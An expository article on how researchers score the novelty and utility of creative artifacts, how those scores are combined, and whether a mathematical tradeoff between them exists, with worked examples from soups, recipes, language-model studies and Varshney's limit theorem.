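# Measuring the novelty and utility of creative work in degrees, and whether the two conflict

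## What novelty, utility and creativity mean, and how their scores are combined

Psychologists and computer scientists usually define creativity as making things that are both novel and useful. Researchers call the thing made an artifact, whether it is an idea, a poem, a recipe, a machine or a mathematical proof. Novelty is how far an artifact differs from what already exists or from what somebody expects. Utility is how well it does what the task requires. An artifact can have a little or a lot of each, which raises the questions of how to measure the two amounts, how to combine them into a creativity score, and whether more of one necessarily means less of the other. Several researchers have argued that it does, and they call this the novelty-utility tradeoff.

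Psychologists call the two-part definition "the standard definition". Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, credits the earliest version to Morris Stein, who in 1953 described creative work as novel work that people accept as "tenable or useful or satisfying". Later writers have replaced "useful" with "effective", "valuable", "adaptive" or "appropriate". These words set different requirements, since a tenable idea only has to be coherent, while a valuable one has to be worth something to someone.

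Most theorists hold that novelty alone is not enough for creativity, since a random string of letters may be new. Kant, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), remarked that "there can be original nonsense". The utility half of the definition has drawn more objections. Ingenious instruments of torture seem creative but are not good. The philosopher Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply that a torture device can be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose. The psychologist Robert Weisberg, whom Abraham quotes, would drop value from the definition because judgments of value shift over time, and judgments of creativity would shift with them. Scoring utility against a stated task addresses most of the torture cases and some of Weisberg's worry. It helps less in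 the arts, where often nobody states the task in advance.

Some definitions add a third part. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, requires ideas to be "new, surprising, and valuable", and the United States Patent Office asks whether an invention is new, useful and nonobvious. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) illustrates the third part with the Pelton water wheel, which two men invented independently in the California goldfields. The wheels were indistinguishable, so they were equally useful, and each man thought his own was new. One of them, Hesse, saw his wheel as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier device and never applied for a patent. Pelton discovered his through a lucky accident and did apply. Simonton considers Pelton's wheel more creative because it surprised its maker more. This kind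 of surprise depends on how the maker arrived at the artifact, so a researcher who has only the artifact must leave it out or treat it as part of novelty, for instance by measuring how much the artifact changes an observer's expectations.

### Novel compared with what

An artifact is novel only relative to a reference set, the things someone compares it with. *DeepCreativity* (2022) describes two common choices, the known artifacts of the same class and whatever a particular observer has experienced before.

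Boden gave the best-known version of this distinction. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, but she did not copy it, and Boden thinks it would be wrong to deny her credit. An idea that is new to the person who has it is P-creative, for "psychological", and an idea that nobody has had before is H-creative, for "historical". Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative, but many ideas are only P-creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Newton's calculus as an example of work that would still be creative even if Leibniz had invented calculus first.

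Confusing the two can be embarrassing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had solved several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a website listed as open. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution. The reference set for "open" was therefore the work Bloom knew, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

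Whether a system's attempts become more or less novel can depend on the reference set, even within the same runs. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied AI agents that try one solution after another in machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They scored each attempt's novelty from 0 to 4, once against the agent's own earlier attempts and once against the task's public human solutions, which numbered between 877 and 3,747. As GPT-5's runs went on, novelty against its own earlier attempts fell because the agent settled into refining one approach. Novelty against the human solutions rose because that approach moved further and further from anything people had tried.

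The observer's knowledge matters for the same reason. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) point out that what looks very original to an outsider may look pedestrian to someone who knows the field.

The simplest measure of novelty is whether the reference set already contains the artifact. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind. In one of its tasks, a language model trains on triplets from a hidden family tree, each made up of two siblings followed by their parent, and must then produce new triplets of the same form. The score is the number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training data, divided by the total number of outputs. If a model produces 100 triplets, 60 of them are correct and absent from the training data, and 15 of those 60 are repeats, it scores 0.45.

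Scoring novelty as 0 or 1 has advantages. Nobody can dispute whether a triplet was in the training data, and the share of unseen outputs across a batch does vary by degree. But a single output scores 1 whether it differs from a training example in one trivial detail or is unlike anything in the training data. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, and add that utility is scored just as crudely, since an output is either coherent or not. This is a serious problem for studying a tradeoff, because when novelty and utility can each only be 0 or 1, one output can't be slightly less novel and slightly more useful than another. Nagarajan and colleagues concede that their form of novelty is far simpler than the real world demands, and say they chose it for rigour.

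A graded score can still measure the wrong thing. N-gram novelty, a popular measure for text, counts how many of a text's short word sequences do not appear in a reference body of writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared this measure with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. N-gram novelty rose with judged creativity, but about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative by the experts.

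### Four ways to combine the scores

Once each quality has a number, the obvious move is to add them. Simonton objects with two examples. Someone who invents the wheel in the twenty-first century has made something very useful with no novelty whatever. Someone who designs an aeroplane entirely of cinderblocks has made something highly novel that will never leave the runway. Under a sum both come out as very creative. Under a product both score zero, because anything times zero is zero. With surprise included the formula is

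C = N × U × S,

where C is creativity, N novelty, U utility and S surprise, each running from 0 to 1. The same total can arise in different ways. An idea with N = 0.5, U = 1 and S = 0.5 scores 0.25, and so does an idea with N = 1, U = 0.5 and S = 0.5. Simonton counts this as a merit, since it leaves room for people and cultures that prize novelty and for others that prize usefulness.

The argument for multiplying the scores depends on scales with a true zero, like those for height or weight, where 0 means that the quality is absent. Multiplying all the novelty scores by ten leaves the ranking under a product unchanged, but adding one to all of them can reverse it. Under a sum, adding one has no effect on the ranking, but multiplying by ten can reverse it. Many questionnaires run from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning "not at all". On such a scale the cinderblock aeroplane gets 5 × 1 = 5 and beats a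 modest idea that gets 2 × 2 = 4, which multiplying was meant to prevent.

The two examples also prove less than they seem to. They show that the total should be zero when either quality is missing, and many formulas other than the plain product have that property. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, prefer one of them, the weighted geometric mean

C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1,

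in which O is originality, their word for novelty, and the exponents set how much each quality counts. They complain that the plain product turns two middling scores of 0.5 into a poor-looking 0.25. If both scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the median product is only about 0.19. With equal weights the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. Taking a square root never changes which of two artifacts comes out ahead, however, so this repair affects how a score reads and not who wins. Unequal weights do change the order.

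Two other rules avoid a blended score. A threshold rule discards every artifact below a minimum utility and ranks the rest by novelty. A frontier rule keeps an artifact unless another matches or beats it on both scores, and it leaves the kept artifacts unranked. The table applies all four rules to an invented example of five scored soups for a canteen that wants something new on its menu.

| Soup | Novelty | Utility | Sum | Product | Novelty rank if utility must reach 0.6 | On the frontier? |
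|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.095 | 2nd | yes |
| Tomato and peach | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.280 | 1st | yes |
| Beetroot and coffee | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.300 | out | yes |
| Pine needle | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.200 | out | yes |
| Cabbage and banana | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.225 | out | no |

Pine needle soup ranks first by the sum, beetroot and coffee by the product, and tomato and peach under the threshold. Tomato and peach also ranks first by a geometric mean that gives utility a weight of 0.7, the figure Kim and Runco offer as an example for a setting that values usefulness. Cabbage and banana is the only soup nobody has a reason to pick, because beetroot and coffee scores higher on both novelty and utility. The product still ranks cabbage and banana third, above two soups on the frontier.

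Raising the threshold step by step picks out each soup on the frontier in turn and never picks cabbage and banana. If the canteen requires a utility of only 0.2, pine needle wins. At 0.5 the winner is beetroot and coffee, at 0.6 tomato and peach, and at 0.9 plain tomato. Neither rule needs a true zero or a common unit, only an order from less to more on each score, though the threshold also needs someone to choose the cutoff. In practice people mix the rules. Kim and Runco describe a system for open-ended mathematics exercises that gives an answer a utility of zero if it breaks any constraint. The system scores the utility of valid answers by how well they perform compared with each other, then combines that score with originality.

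So a claim that one recipe, person or model is "more creative" than another may depend as much on the formula that combines the scores as on the artifacts. When testing for a tradeoff between novelty and utility, it is better to keep their scores separate.

### Three claims under one name

Even with the scores kept apart, "there is a tradeoff between novelty and utility" can mean at least three things.

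It can be a claim about the attainable maximum: the more utility one demands, the lower the highest novelty one can reach. In symbols, the quantity of interest is

N\*(u) = max { N(x) : U(x) ≥ u },

the greatest novelty among all artifacts x whose utility is at least u. For the soups it is 1.00 when u is 0.2, 0.60 when u is 0.5 and 0.10 when u is 0.9. Part of this claim is true by logic alone. Raising the bar can only remove candidates, so the maximum can never go up. What needs an argument is that it actually goes down, and how steeply. Finding a good artifact shows that a certain level is reachable, but no number of disappointing ones shows that a higher level is out of reach. That takes a proof or a complete search.

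The claim that novelty and utility conflict can mean that they are negatively correlated, so that the more novel artifacts in a collection tend to be less useful. The correlation depends heavily on what is in the collection. Across the five soups it is −0.96. Adding five botched, unoriginal soups that score 0.05 on both novelty and utility changes it to +0.23, although the frontier has not moved. The relationship also varies between collections of real text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, higher n-gram novelty was associated with less pragmatic wording (wording that fits its context less well) in the output of open-source language models, but not in human writing.

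A negative correlation between novelty and utility can result from the maker's skill. Simonton treats the novelty of an idea as roughly one minus the probability that its maker would come up with it. A maker who already knows what works will think of useful ideas most readily, so those ideas will score low on novelty. A very useful idea can still be very improbable, and therefore very novel.

Or it can be a claim that an intervention, such as a new instruction, a different setting or an extra requirement, raises one score and thereby lowers the other. Abraham mentions one such claim, the psychologist Hans Eysenck's idea that looser standards of relevance make thinking more original. Whether an intervention has this effect depends heavily on the starting point. A cook who replaces cabbage and banana with beetroot and coffee gains on both scores, because the first soup lay below the frontier.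 If the first soup is already on the frontier, no exchange within the table improves both. When an intervention does lower one score, the reason may be the method used to produce the work. Schapiro and colleagues cite a mathematical limit derived by Lav Varshney in 2019 and report that a similar tradeoff holds for small language models, whose output became less novel as the number of utility constraints grew. The experiment shows only what those models produced, so more novel artifacts that satisfied every constraint may have existed.

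In the Kaggle study, the relation between novelty and performance depends on how it is measured. Among human solutions that reached medal standard, Bhushan and colleagues found that average novelty rose with the medal, from 0.29 for bronze to 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold, which is a positive correlation rather than a tradeoff. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, nearly twice the figure for gold, but only about 21% of its runs reached medal level. The researchers also tested whether a step towards more novelty came with a change in performance, and found almost no relation, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.06 for humans and agents alike. The two results are not fully comparable, because the medal figures measure novelty against other people's work and the step-by-step figures measure it against the solver's own earlier attempts. The researchers also did not assign the steps at random,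 as a proper test of an intervention would require. Still, the step-by-step figures give no sign that pushing a solver towards novelty would improve performance, which a reader might expect from the medal figures alone. Neither set of figures shows how novel a gold-medal solution could be.

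## Formulas that measure novelty in degrees

Testing any of the three tradeoff claims requires a novelty score. Researchers calculate this score in five main ways, and the same artifact can look very novel by one method and ordinary by another.

### Distance to the nearest known artifacts

Suppose each artifact is a list of numbers, such as the grams of each ingredient in a soup. The list marks a point in space, and a new artifact is novel if its point lies far from the points of known ones. In the simplest formula,

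N(x) = min { d(x, t) : t ∈ T },

x is the new artifact, T is the reference set and d(x, t) is the distance between x and a known artifact t. Novelty is then the distance to the closest known artifact. A variant averages the distances to the k closest. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, prefer the minimum because an exact copy then always scores zero. An average over several neighbours can give a copy a positive score, since the copy still lies some way from the other neighbours.

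Measuring novelty as the distance to the closest known artifact ignores patterns among the artifacts. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (Canaan, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the known artifacts are the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the new one is (10, 100). The closest known point is (3, 9), so the novelty is √(7² + 91²), or about 91. But all five points lie on the curve y = x², and an observer who had noticed the curve would have predicted the new point exactly. The point (2, 5) breaks the pattern but scores only 1, because it is close to (2, 4).

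Distance also depends on the units used. Suppose a known soup cooks for 30 minutes with 5 grams of salt. A soup that cooks for 45 minutes with the same salt is 15 units away, and one that cooks for 30 minutes with 15 grams of salt is 10 units away. If the cook measures time in hours, the first distance shrinks to 0.25 and the second stays at 10, so the saltier soup is now farther from the known one. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of nearest-neighbour methods. Another is that distances become less informative when very many numbers describe each artifact.

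For pictures and text, researchers usually use a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar items should get similar embeddings. Yang and Tuzhilin applied the minimum distance to paintings, using three different embeddings. For chess, they used a binary novelty score, giving a move 1 if no earlier game in their database contained it and 0 otherwise. They scored surprise separately, as a move's distance from the average of earlier players' moves in the same position. The novelty and surprise scores had a correlation of 0.48, so they overlap only partly. Novelty had a slight negative correlation with value (−0.15), but this may not indicate a tradeoff. The value score was a chess engine's evaluation, which is positive when White is likelier to win, so it may reflect who was ahead more than how good the move was.

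### Semantic distance between the parts

Another approach looks inside the artifact and measures how far apart its own parts lie in meaning. The idea is that joining distant concepts is more novel than joining close ones. A common formula is

N(x) = average of [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)] over all pairs of parts i and j,

where vᵢ is the vector for part i, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a dish combines garlic, onion and chocolate, with cosines of 0.8 for garlic and onion, 0.2 for garlic and chocolate, and 0.1 for onion and chocolate. The three distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the dish scores 0.63. The Divergent Association Task, a test in which people list words as unrelated as they can, uses the same kind of average. Varshney, Rajani and Socher (2020), in *Explaining Creative Artifacts*, propose the length of the shortest path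 through all the parts instead.

This formula does not include any known artifacts. Mexican cooks have long put chocolate in savoury sauces, but the combination still scores high as long as the ingredients' vectors are far apart. The reference set affects the score only indirectly, through the text used to compute the vectors.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether the average separates creative texts from uncreative ones. They had a language model pick out five core concepts from each text, and compared 30 creative with 30 uncreative examples in each of three fields. Film plots by people averaged 0.447 and plots by language models 0.421. Accepted machine-learning papers averaged 0.420 and rejected ones 0.435. Unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems both averaged 0.402. The labels are rough, since a conference may reject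 a novel paper, and annotators who compared pairs of examples agreed with the labels only 73% of the time. But the tie between the solutions still shows a weakness in the average. The researchers had tried to keep the tools similar across the two kinds of solution, so the novelty lay mostly in how people used the objects, and an average over pairs of concepts leaves that out.

A similar problem arises with stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get lower ratings, perhaps because their ideas were poorly connected.

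### Unseen word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or letters, and the formula for n-gram novelty is

N(x) = (number of n-grams in x that do not occur in T) ÷ (number of n-grams in x).

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates n-gram novelty by comparing the letters of "lloyd" with the reference text "hello world". Only one of the five single letters, the y, is new. Two of the four pairs ("oy" and "yd"), two of the three triplets and both four-letter runs are new. The word therefore scores 0.20, 0.50, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on whether n is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

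The choice of n, the number of words in each sequence, can reverse a comparison. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared the output of early language models with human text that was not in their training data. In the human text, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences were new, compared with 2–3% and 17–22% in the models' output. For sequences longer than six words, the models' output had a higher share of new ones than the human text.

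The Creativity Index is meant to avoid reliance on a single n. It averages the share of words that lie in unseen sequences over a range of sequence lengths. Lu and colleagues found that the score also depends on the range and the reference text. They scored the same film plots against samples of the Pile and Dolma, two large text collections for training language models.

| Reference text | Sequence lengths | Plots by people | Plots by language models | Gap |
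|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Pile | 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Dolma | 5 only | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Dolma | 5 to 11 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

People come out ahead in every row, but the largest gap is more than four times the smallest. These choices would not change a conclusion about which group is more novel, but they would change an estimate of how much novelty is lost for a given gain in utility.

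A low share of unseen sequences is better evidence that a text lacks novelty than a high share is that it has it. Someone who repeats a passage word for word has normally repeated its meaning too, but new wording can express an old idea or no idea. *Death of the Novel(ty)* reported that expert writers judged most of the highly unusual expressions uncreative, and Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the Creativity Index and readers' ratings of creativity. In response, Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the unseen share a with a quality score q using the harmonic mean, 2aq ÷ (a + q). A text that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.18, while a text that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

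### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how improbable an artifact is:

S(x) = −ln p(x).

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In a collection of ten recipes, nine with garlic and one with vanilla, each ingredient's probability can be set to its share of the recipes. A new vanilla recipe then has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30 nats, and a new garlic recipe has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats.

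A language model gives each word a probability given the words before it, so a text's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their surprisals are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, which add up to 6.91. Longer texts have higher totals, so researchers usually take the average per word, here 2.30. Raising e to that average gives the perplexity, here 10, meaning the words were on average as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options.

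Perplexity is a poor measure of creativity. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, film plots written by people had slightly lower perplexity than those written by language models, 7.03 against 7.36, with much overlap. In the story study, Tutone and colleagues found that higher perplexity went with slightly lower ratings on almost every quality. The strongest correlation was −0.23, with effectiveness. Perplexity did not rise with readers' ratings of creativity either, so the correlation is better evidence that people dislike hard-to-predict wording than that novelty conflicts with utility. Even when the researchers had a language model rate the stories and calculated perplexity with the same model, stories with higher perplexity got lower ratings for novelty and originality.

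The standard counterexample to surprisal as a measure of novelty is a television screen full of static. If the screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random, every frame has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and a surprisal of 693 nats, yet the viewer is soon bored. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, use the example to distinguish surprisal from changes in what the viewer believes.

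Part of the problem is that surprisal doesn't account for the alternatives. *DeepCreativity* points out that each of ten equally likely events is improbable, though nobody is surprised when one happens. Some researchers therefore compare an event with the most likely one, for example by subtracting the most likely event's surprisal from its own. Each of the ten events then scores zero, while the vanilla recipe scores 2.30 − 0.11 = 2.20 nats, allowing for rounding.

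### Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how much an artifact changes an observer's beliefs. If p(m) is the probability the observer gave to possibility m before seeing the artifact and q(m) the probability afterwards, then

B = Σ q(m) ln [q(m) ÷ p(m)],

where the sum runs over all possibilities. This is the relative entropy of the new beliefs with respect to the old ones. It is zero if nothing changes.

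Let the observer's beliefs be the ingredient shares in the recipe collection. They start at 0.9 for garlic and 0.1 for vanilla. A new vanilla recipe moves them to 9/11 and 2/11, so

B = (9/11) ln [(9/11) ÷ 0.9] + (2/11) ln [(2/11) ÷ 0.1] ≈ −0.078 + 0.109 = 0.031 nats.

A new garlic recipe changes them to 10/11 and 1/11, which gives only 0.0005 nats. A larger collection could have a thousand recipes, 900 with garlic and 100 with vanilla.

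| Known recipes | New recipe | Surprisal (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | garlic | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | vanilla | 2.30 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | garlic | 0.11 | 0.00000006 |
| 1,000 | vanilla | 2.30 | 0.0000045 |

The vanilla recipe's Bayesian surprise falls by a factor of nearly 7,000, because one recipe barely changes beliefs based on a thousand others. Its surprisal stays the same, because vanilla still makes up a tenth of the collection. Yang and Tuzhilin object to Bayesian surprise for this reason. For paintings, they calculate surprisal from a probability distribution fitted to earlier works.

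Their objection is weaker if the scores are only used for ranking. Vanilla's score is 65 times garlic's with ten recipes and 81 times garlic's with a thousand, so the order and the rough proportions hold. The flattening is a problem when someone adds the score to a utility score, because a novelty term of 0.0000045 barely changes the total. It also means that scores from a large reference set can't be compared with scores from a small one.

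The formula has the opposite problem with an ingredient nobody has used. If saffron starts with a probability of zero, the formula divides by zero and the first saffron recipe scores infinity. Researchers usually fix this by giving every ingredient some probability in advance. If they add one imaginary recipe for each of the three ingredients, saffron scores about 0.025 nats and vanilla about 0.013. Both scores depend on how many imaginary recipes they add.

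Other versions replace the recipe counts with the beliefs of a neural network. *DeepCreativity* estimates how much training on a new poem would change a network's internal weights. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches scientific data for surprising patterns. The system asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an analysis, and then asks again with the results. If the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the analysis and once out of 10 after, its expected belief under their formula falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the Bayesian surprise is about 2.4 nats. The system counts a surprise only if the belief crosses a threshold, usually 0.5. Each score depends on one hypothesis and a fixed number of answers, so it does not shrink as the database grows. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings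 that were surprising by this measure also surprised experts in the field.

The system used its earlier results to come up with new hypotheses, but not to update the starting beliefs from which it calculated surprise. A finding could therefore count as surprising even if it followed from an earlier one. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) corrects this by updating the model's starting beliefs with evidence from earlier hypotheses. A search that used the updated beliefs accumulated 31% more surprise, on average, than the original search.

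### Chef Watson

IBM's recipe generator, which became known as Chef Watson, was an early system that scored both novelty and utility by degree. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (Varshney, Pinel and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. A user picked a key ingredient, a regional cuisine and a type of dish. The system then generated thousands or millions of ingredient lists and scored the novelty of each by its Bayesian surprise relative to known recipes.

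For utility, the system predicted how pleasant the dish would smell. The researchers took human ratings of 70 chemical compounds and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the rating from properties such as a molecule's number of heavy atoms. They assumed that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a weighted sum of the pleasantness of its compounds, so they could estimate scores for ingredients and then for whole dishes, including dishes nobody had cooked. A third score measured how well the ingredients paired. The system ranked the lists by these scores, and a person made the final choice, usually from the top ten.

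Varshney and colleagues report that judges rated some of the system's recipes, such as a Caymanian plantain dessert, as more creative than existing recipes from online collections. The two formulas were not solely responsible for that success, since a person usually chose the dish and a cook prepared it. The pleasantness score is a weighted sum, so it doesn't account for clashes between pleasant ingredients or penalize a combination for being strange. If odd combinations do tend to taste worse, the pleasantness score would not show that tradeoff, and only the pairing score would reflect some of the clashes. The limit that Lav Varshney derived in 2019 concerns the same two quantities, Bayesian surprise and quality.

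### Value and originality from one language model

Chef Watson needed chemical data to score utility. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, get both scores from the probabilities of a language model. They call the result CoVO, for context-based value and originality. For a request z and a response x it is

CoVO = λᵥ ln p(z | x) − λₒ ln p(x | z),

where λᵥ and λₒ are weights. The second term is the surprisal of the response given the request, and serves as originality. The first is high when a reader could work out the request from the response, and serves as value. A good sonnet about the sea should be recognisable as a sonnet about the sea, and should not be the one everybody would have expected.

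The derivation starts from pointwise mutual information, ln p(x | z) − ln p(x), which measures how much more likely the request z makes the response x. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the two terms separate weights. Because p(x) is hard to calculate, they use Bayes' theorem to replace ln p(x) with ln p(x | z) + ln p(z) − ln p(z | x). They drop ln p(z) because it is the same for every response to a given request. Collecting the remaining terms gives the formula.

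A language model continuing a poem would rarely produce the request that prompted it, so to estimate p(z | x), the researchers add a question after the poem, such as "How would you describe this text?" They also average over words so that length does not determine the result, and divide each word's probability by that of the most likely word at that position.

An invented example with equal weights, leaving out that last division, shows where the score can go wrong.

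| Response to a request for a sea sonnet | p(x \| z) | p(z \| x) | Value | Originality | CoVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable sonnet | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Unusual sonnet | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Random characters | 0.001 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 6.91 | 2.30 |

The unusual sonnet scores higher than the predictable one, as it should, but random characters score higher than both. The formula itself contributes to this result. By Bayes' theorem, ln p(z | x) − ln p(x | z) equals ln p(z) − ln p(x), so with equal weights and exact probabilities, the value term cancels out and the score ranks responses only by how improbable they are in general. In practice, the averaging, the division and the added question make the cancellation incomplete, and unequal weights would prevent it.

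Franceschelli and Musolesi used the score, with equal weights, as a reward for training language models. They saw some models drift into meaningless text, and warn that a model can also earn a high value score by repeating the request. A penalty for moving too far from the original model largely prevented these failures. On a benchmark that collects ten answers to each prompt, a small Llama model trained without the penalty went from 4.31 distinct answers to 8.71, while its quality score stayed at about 3.9. Because the benchmark gives repeated answers a quality of zero, about twice as many answers contributed to the same total, which suggests that the average distinct answer got worse. With the penalty, the model gave 7.13 distinct answers and its quality score rose to 4.88. In a separate poetry experiment, training without the penalty cut another Llama model's score for following line-level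 rules of form from 0.36 to 0.08, while training with it cut the score only to 0.30. In these experiments, how much utility the models lost as they gained novelty depended heavily on how the researchers trained them.

### What the formulas leave open

Someone still has to choose the reference set and decide when to update it. Yang and Tuzhilin add chess games to theirs one year at a time, so a move that counted as new in 2021 no longer does in 2022.

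Someone also has to decide which differences count. Yang and Tuzhilin treat Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* on a T-shirt as the same artifact as the painting, though a formula that included the material would put them far apart. Barto and colleagues repeat a lottery example from Günther Palm. The draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 are equally probable, so they have the same surprisal, but the first would astonish everybody. People group draws by how simply they can describe them, and very few can be described as simply as the first. If the formula uses the probabilities of those groups instead of individual draws, the first draw has a much higher surprisal than the second.

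Finally, nonsense can score very well, as Canaan and colleagues point out: random strings are novel both by distance and by prediction error. Some researchers therefore convert novelty into "interestingness" using a Wundt curve, which rises at first and falls once novelty becomes excessive. That may be a sensible way to choose what to show people, but it is not evidence of a tradeoff between novelty and utility, because whoever draws the curve has already assumed that too much novelty is bad. A fair test needs a utility score that doesn't depend on novelty, such as whether the artifact does what the task requires.

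## Mathematical arguments for and against a limit on combined novelty and utility

Of the three tradeoff claims, the one about the attainable maximum is the best suited to mathematical proof, and part of it can be proved in two lines. That proof starts with a fixed set of artifacts, a required utility u and a stricter requirement v.

1. Every artifact with a utility of at least v also has a utility of at least u.
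2. So the most novel artifact that meets v was already a candidate under u, and N\*(v) ≤ N\*(u).

The same goes for logical constraints, because an extra rule can only remove artifacts from those that satisfy the existing rules.

The proof doesn't depend on what novelty and utility are, so it holds for any two qualities. For example, the tallest of a town's residents who weigh at least 100 kilograms can't be taller than the town's tallest resident. But height and weight correlate positively, so counting only the heavy residents raises the average height. The maximum height stays the same if the town's tallest resident weighs at least 100 kilograms. Likewise, a stricter requirement on artifacts can raise their average novelty while lowering the maximum or leaving it unchanged.

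The proof also doesn't show what people will find in practice. Few makers find the most novel artifact that meets their requirements, so an added requirement can lead them to more novel work by pushing them away from their habits. A poet who can choose any subject might write about spring, but can't do so as easily if the poem has to be about a dentist. Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, acknowledge that people are often more creative under more constraints, but contrast this with the best that any system could do, which is what the mathematics describes.

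### A limit on the average output of any system

In *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity*, Lav Varshney (2019) derives a curve for how much novelty is attainable at each level of quality. The theorem covers combinatorial creativity, which means making new artifacts by combining existing elements, as a cook combines ingredients. Quality is a score that depends on the field, such as the predicted pleasantness of a dish. Novelty can be measured as Bayesian surprise relative to the known artifacts. Varshney and Varshney summarise the result as a tradeoff "on average", in which higher quality implies lower novelty and vice versa.

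The curve resembles the capacity-cost relation in information theory, the field that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's theory measures a message by how uncertain the receiver was beforehand. Telling people a fact they already know tells them essentially nothing, as Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* (2022) explains. The capacity of a noisy channel, such as a radio link, is the most information that it can reliably carry per signal. Stronger signals get through the noise better, but they use more power. The capacity-cost relation gives the highest capacity for each power budget:

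C(P) = max { I(X; Y) : average power of X ≤ P }.

Here X is the signal sent, Y is the signal received, and I(X; Y) is their mutual information, or how much Y reveals about X. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing how often to send each signal. In the textbook case of a radio channel with random noise of power 1, the maximum is ½ log₂(1 + P) bits per signal, where P is the signal's power. One bit requires a power of 3, two bits require 15, and three bits require 63. More power always raises the maximum, but each further bit requires a larger increase in power than the last.

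For creativity, novelty replaces information and a loss of quality replaces power. A limit of the same form is

S(q) = max { average novelty : average quality ≥ q },

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing how often to make each artifact. Bayesian surprise makes the likeness closer, because mutual information is also an average relative entropy. It measures how far, on average, knowing which signal was sent shifts the probabilities of what arrives.

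In the canteen example, if every soup must have a utility of at least 0.5, the most novel soup the canteen can serve is beetroot-and-coffee, with a novelty of 0.60. If only the average utility must reach 0.5, it can serve tomato-and-peach soup on half the days and pine-needle soup on the other half. The average utility is then exactly 0.5 and the average novelty 0.675. A limit on averages is therefore looser than a limit on each artifact. The curve also gets steeper as the required average utility rises. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers average novelty by about 0.11 for every 0.1 of utility gained, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers average novelty by about 0.17 for every 0.1.

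Lav Varshney found that the curve's position depends on the field's maturity. Varshney and Varshney explain that a young field has few known artifacts and many unexplored ideas, so more combinations of novelty and quality are attainable. Some of this effect may come from how novelty is measured, because Bayesian surprise shrinks as the reference set grows, as it did for the vanilla recipe. A lower curve in an old field therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cooks are having fewer new ideas.

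The 2019 paper extends the result to audiences whose members differ, and to cases where the quality function has to be estimated from samples. Both situations are normal in cooking. Diners know different dishes, and Chef Watson had only an estimate of pleasantness.

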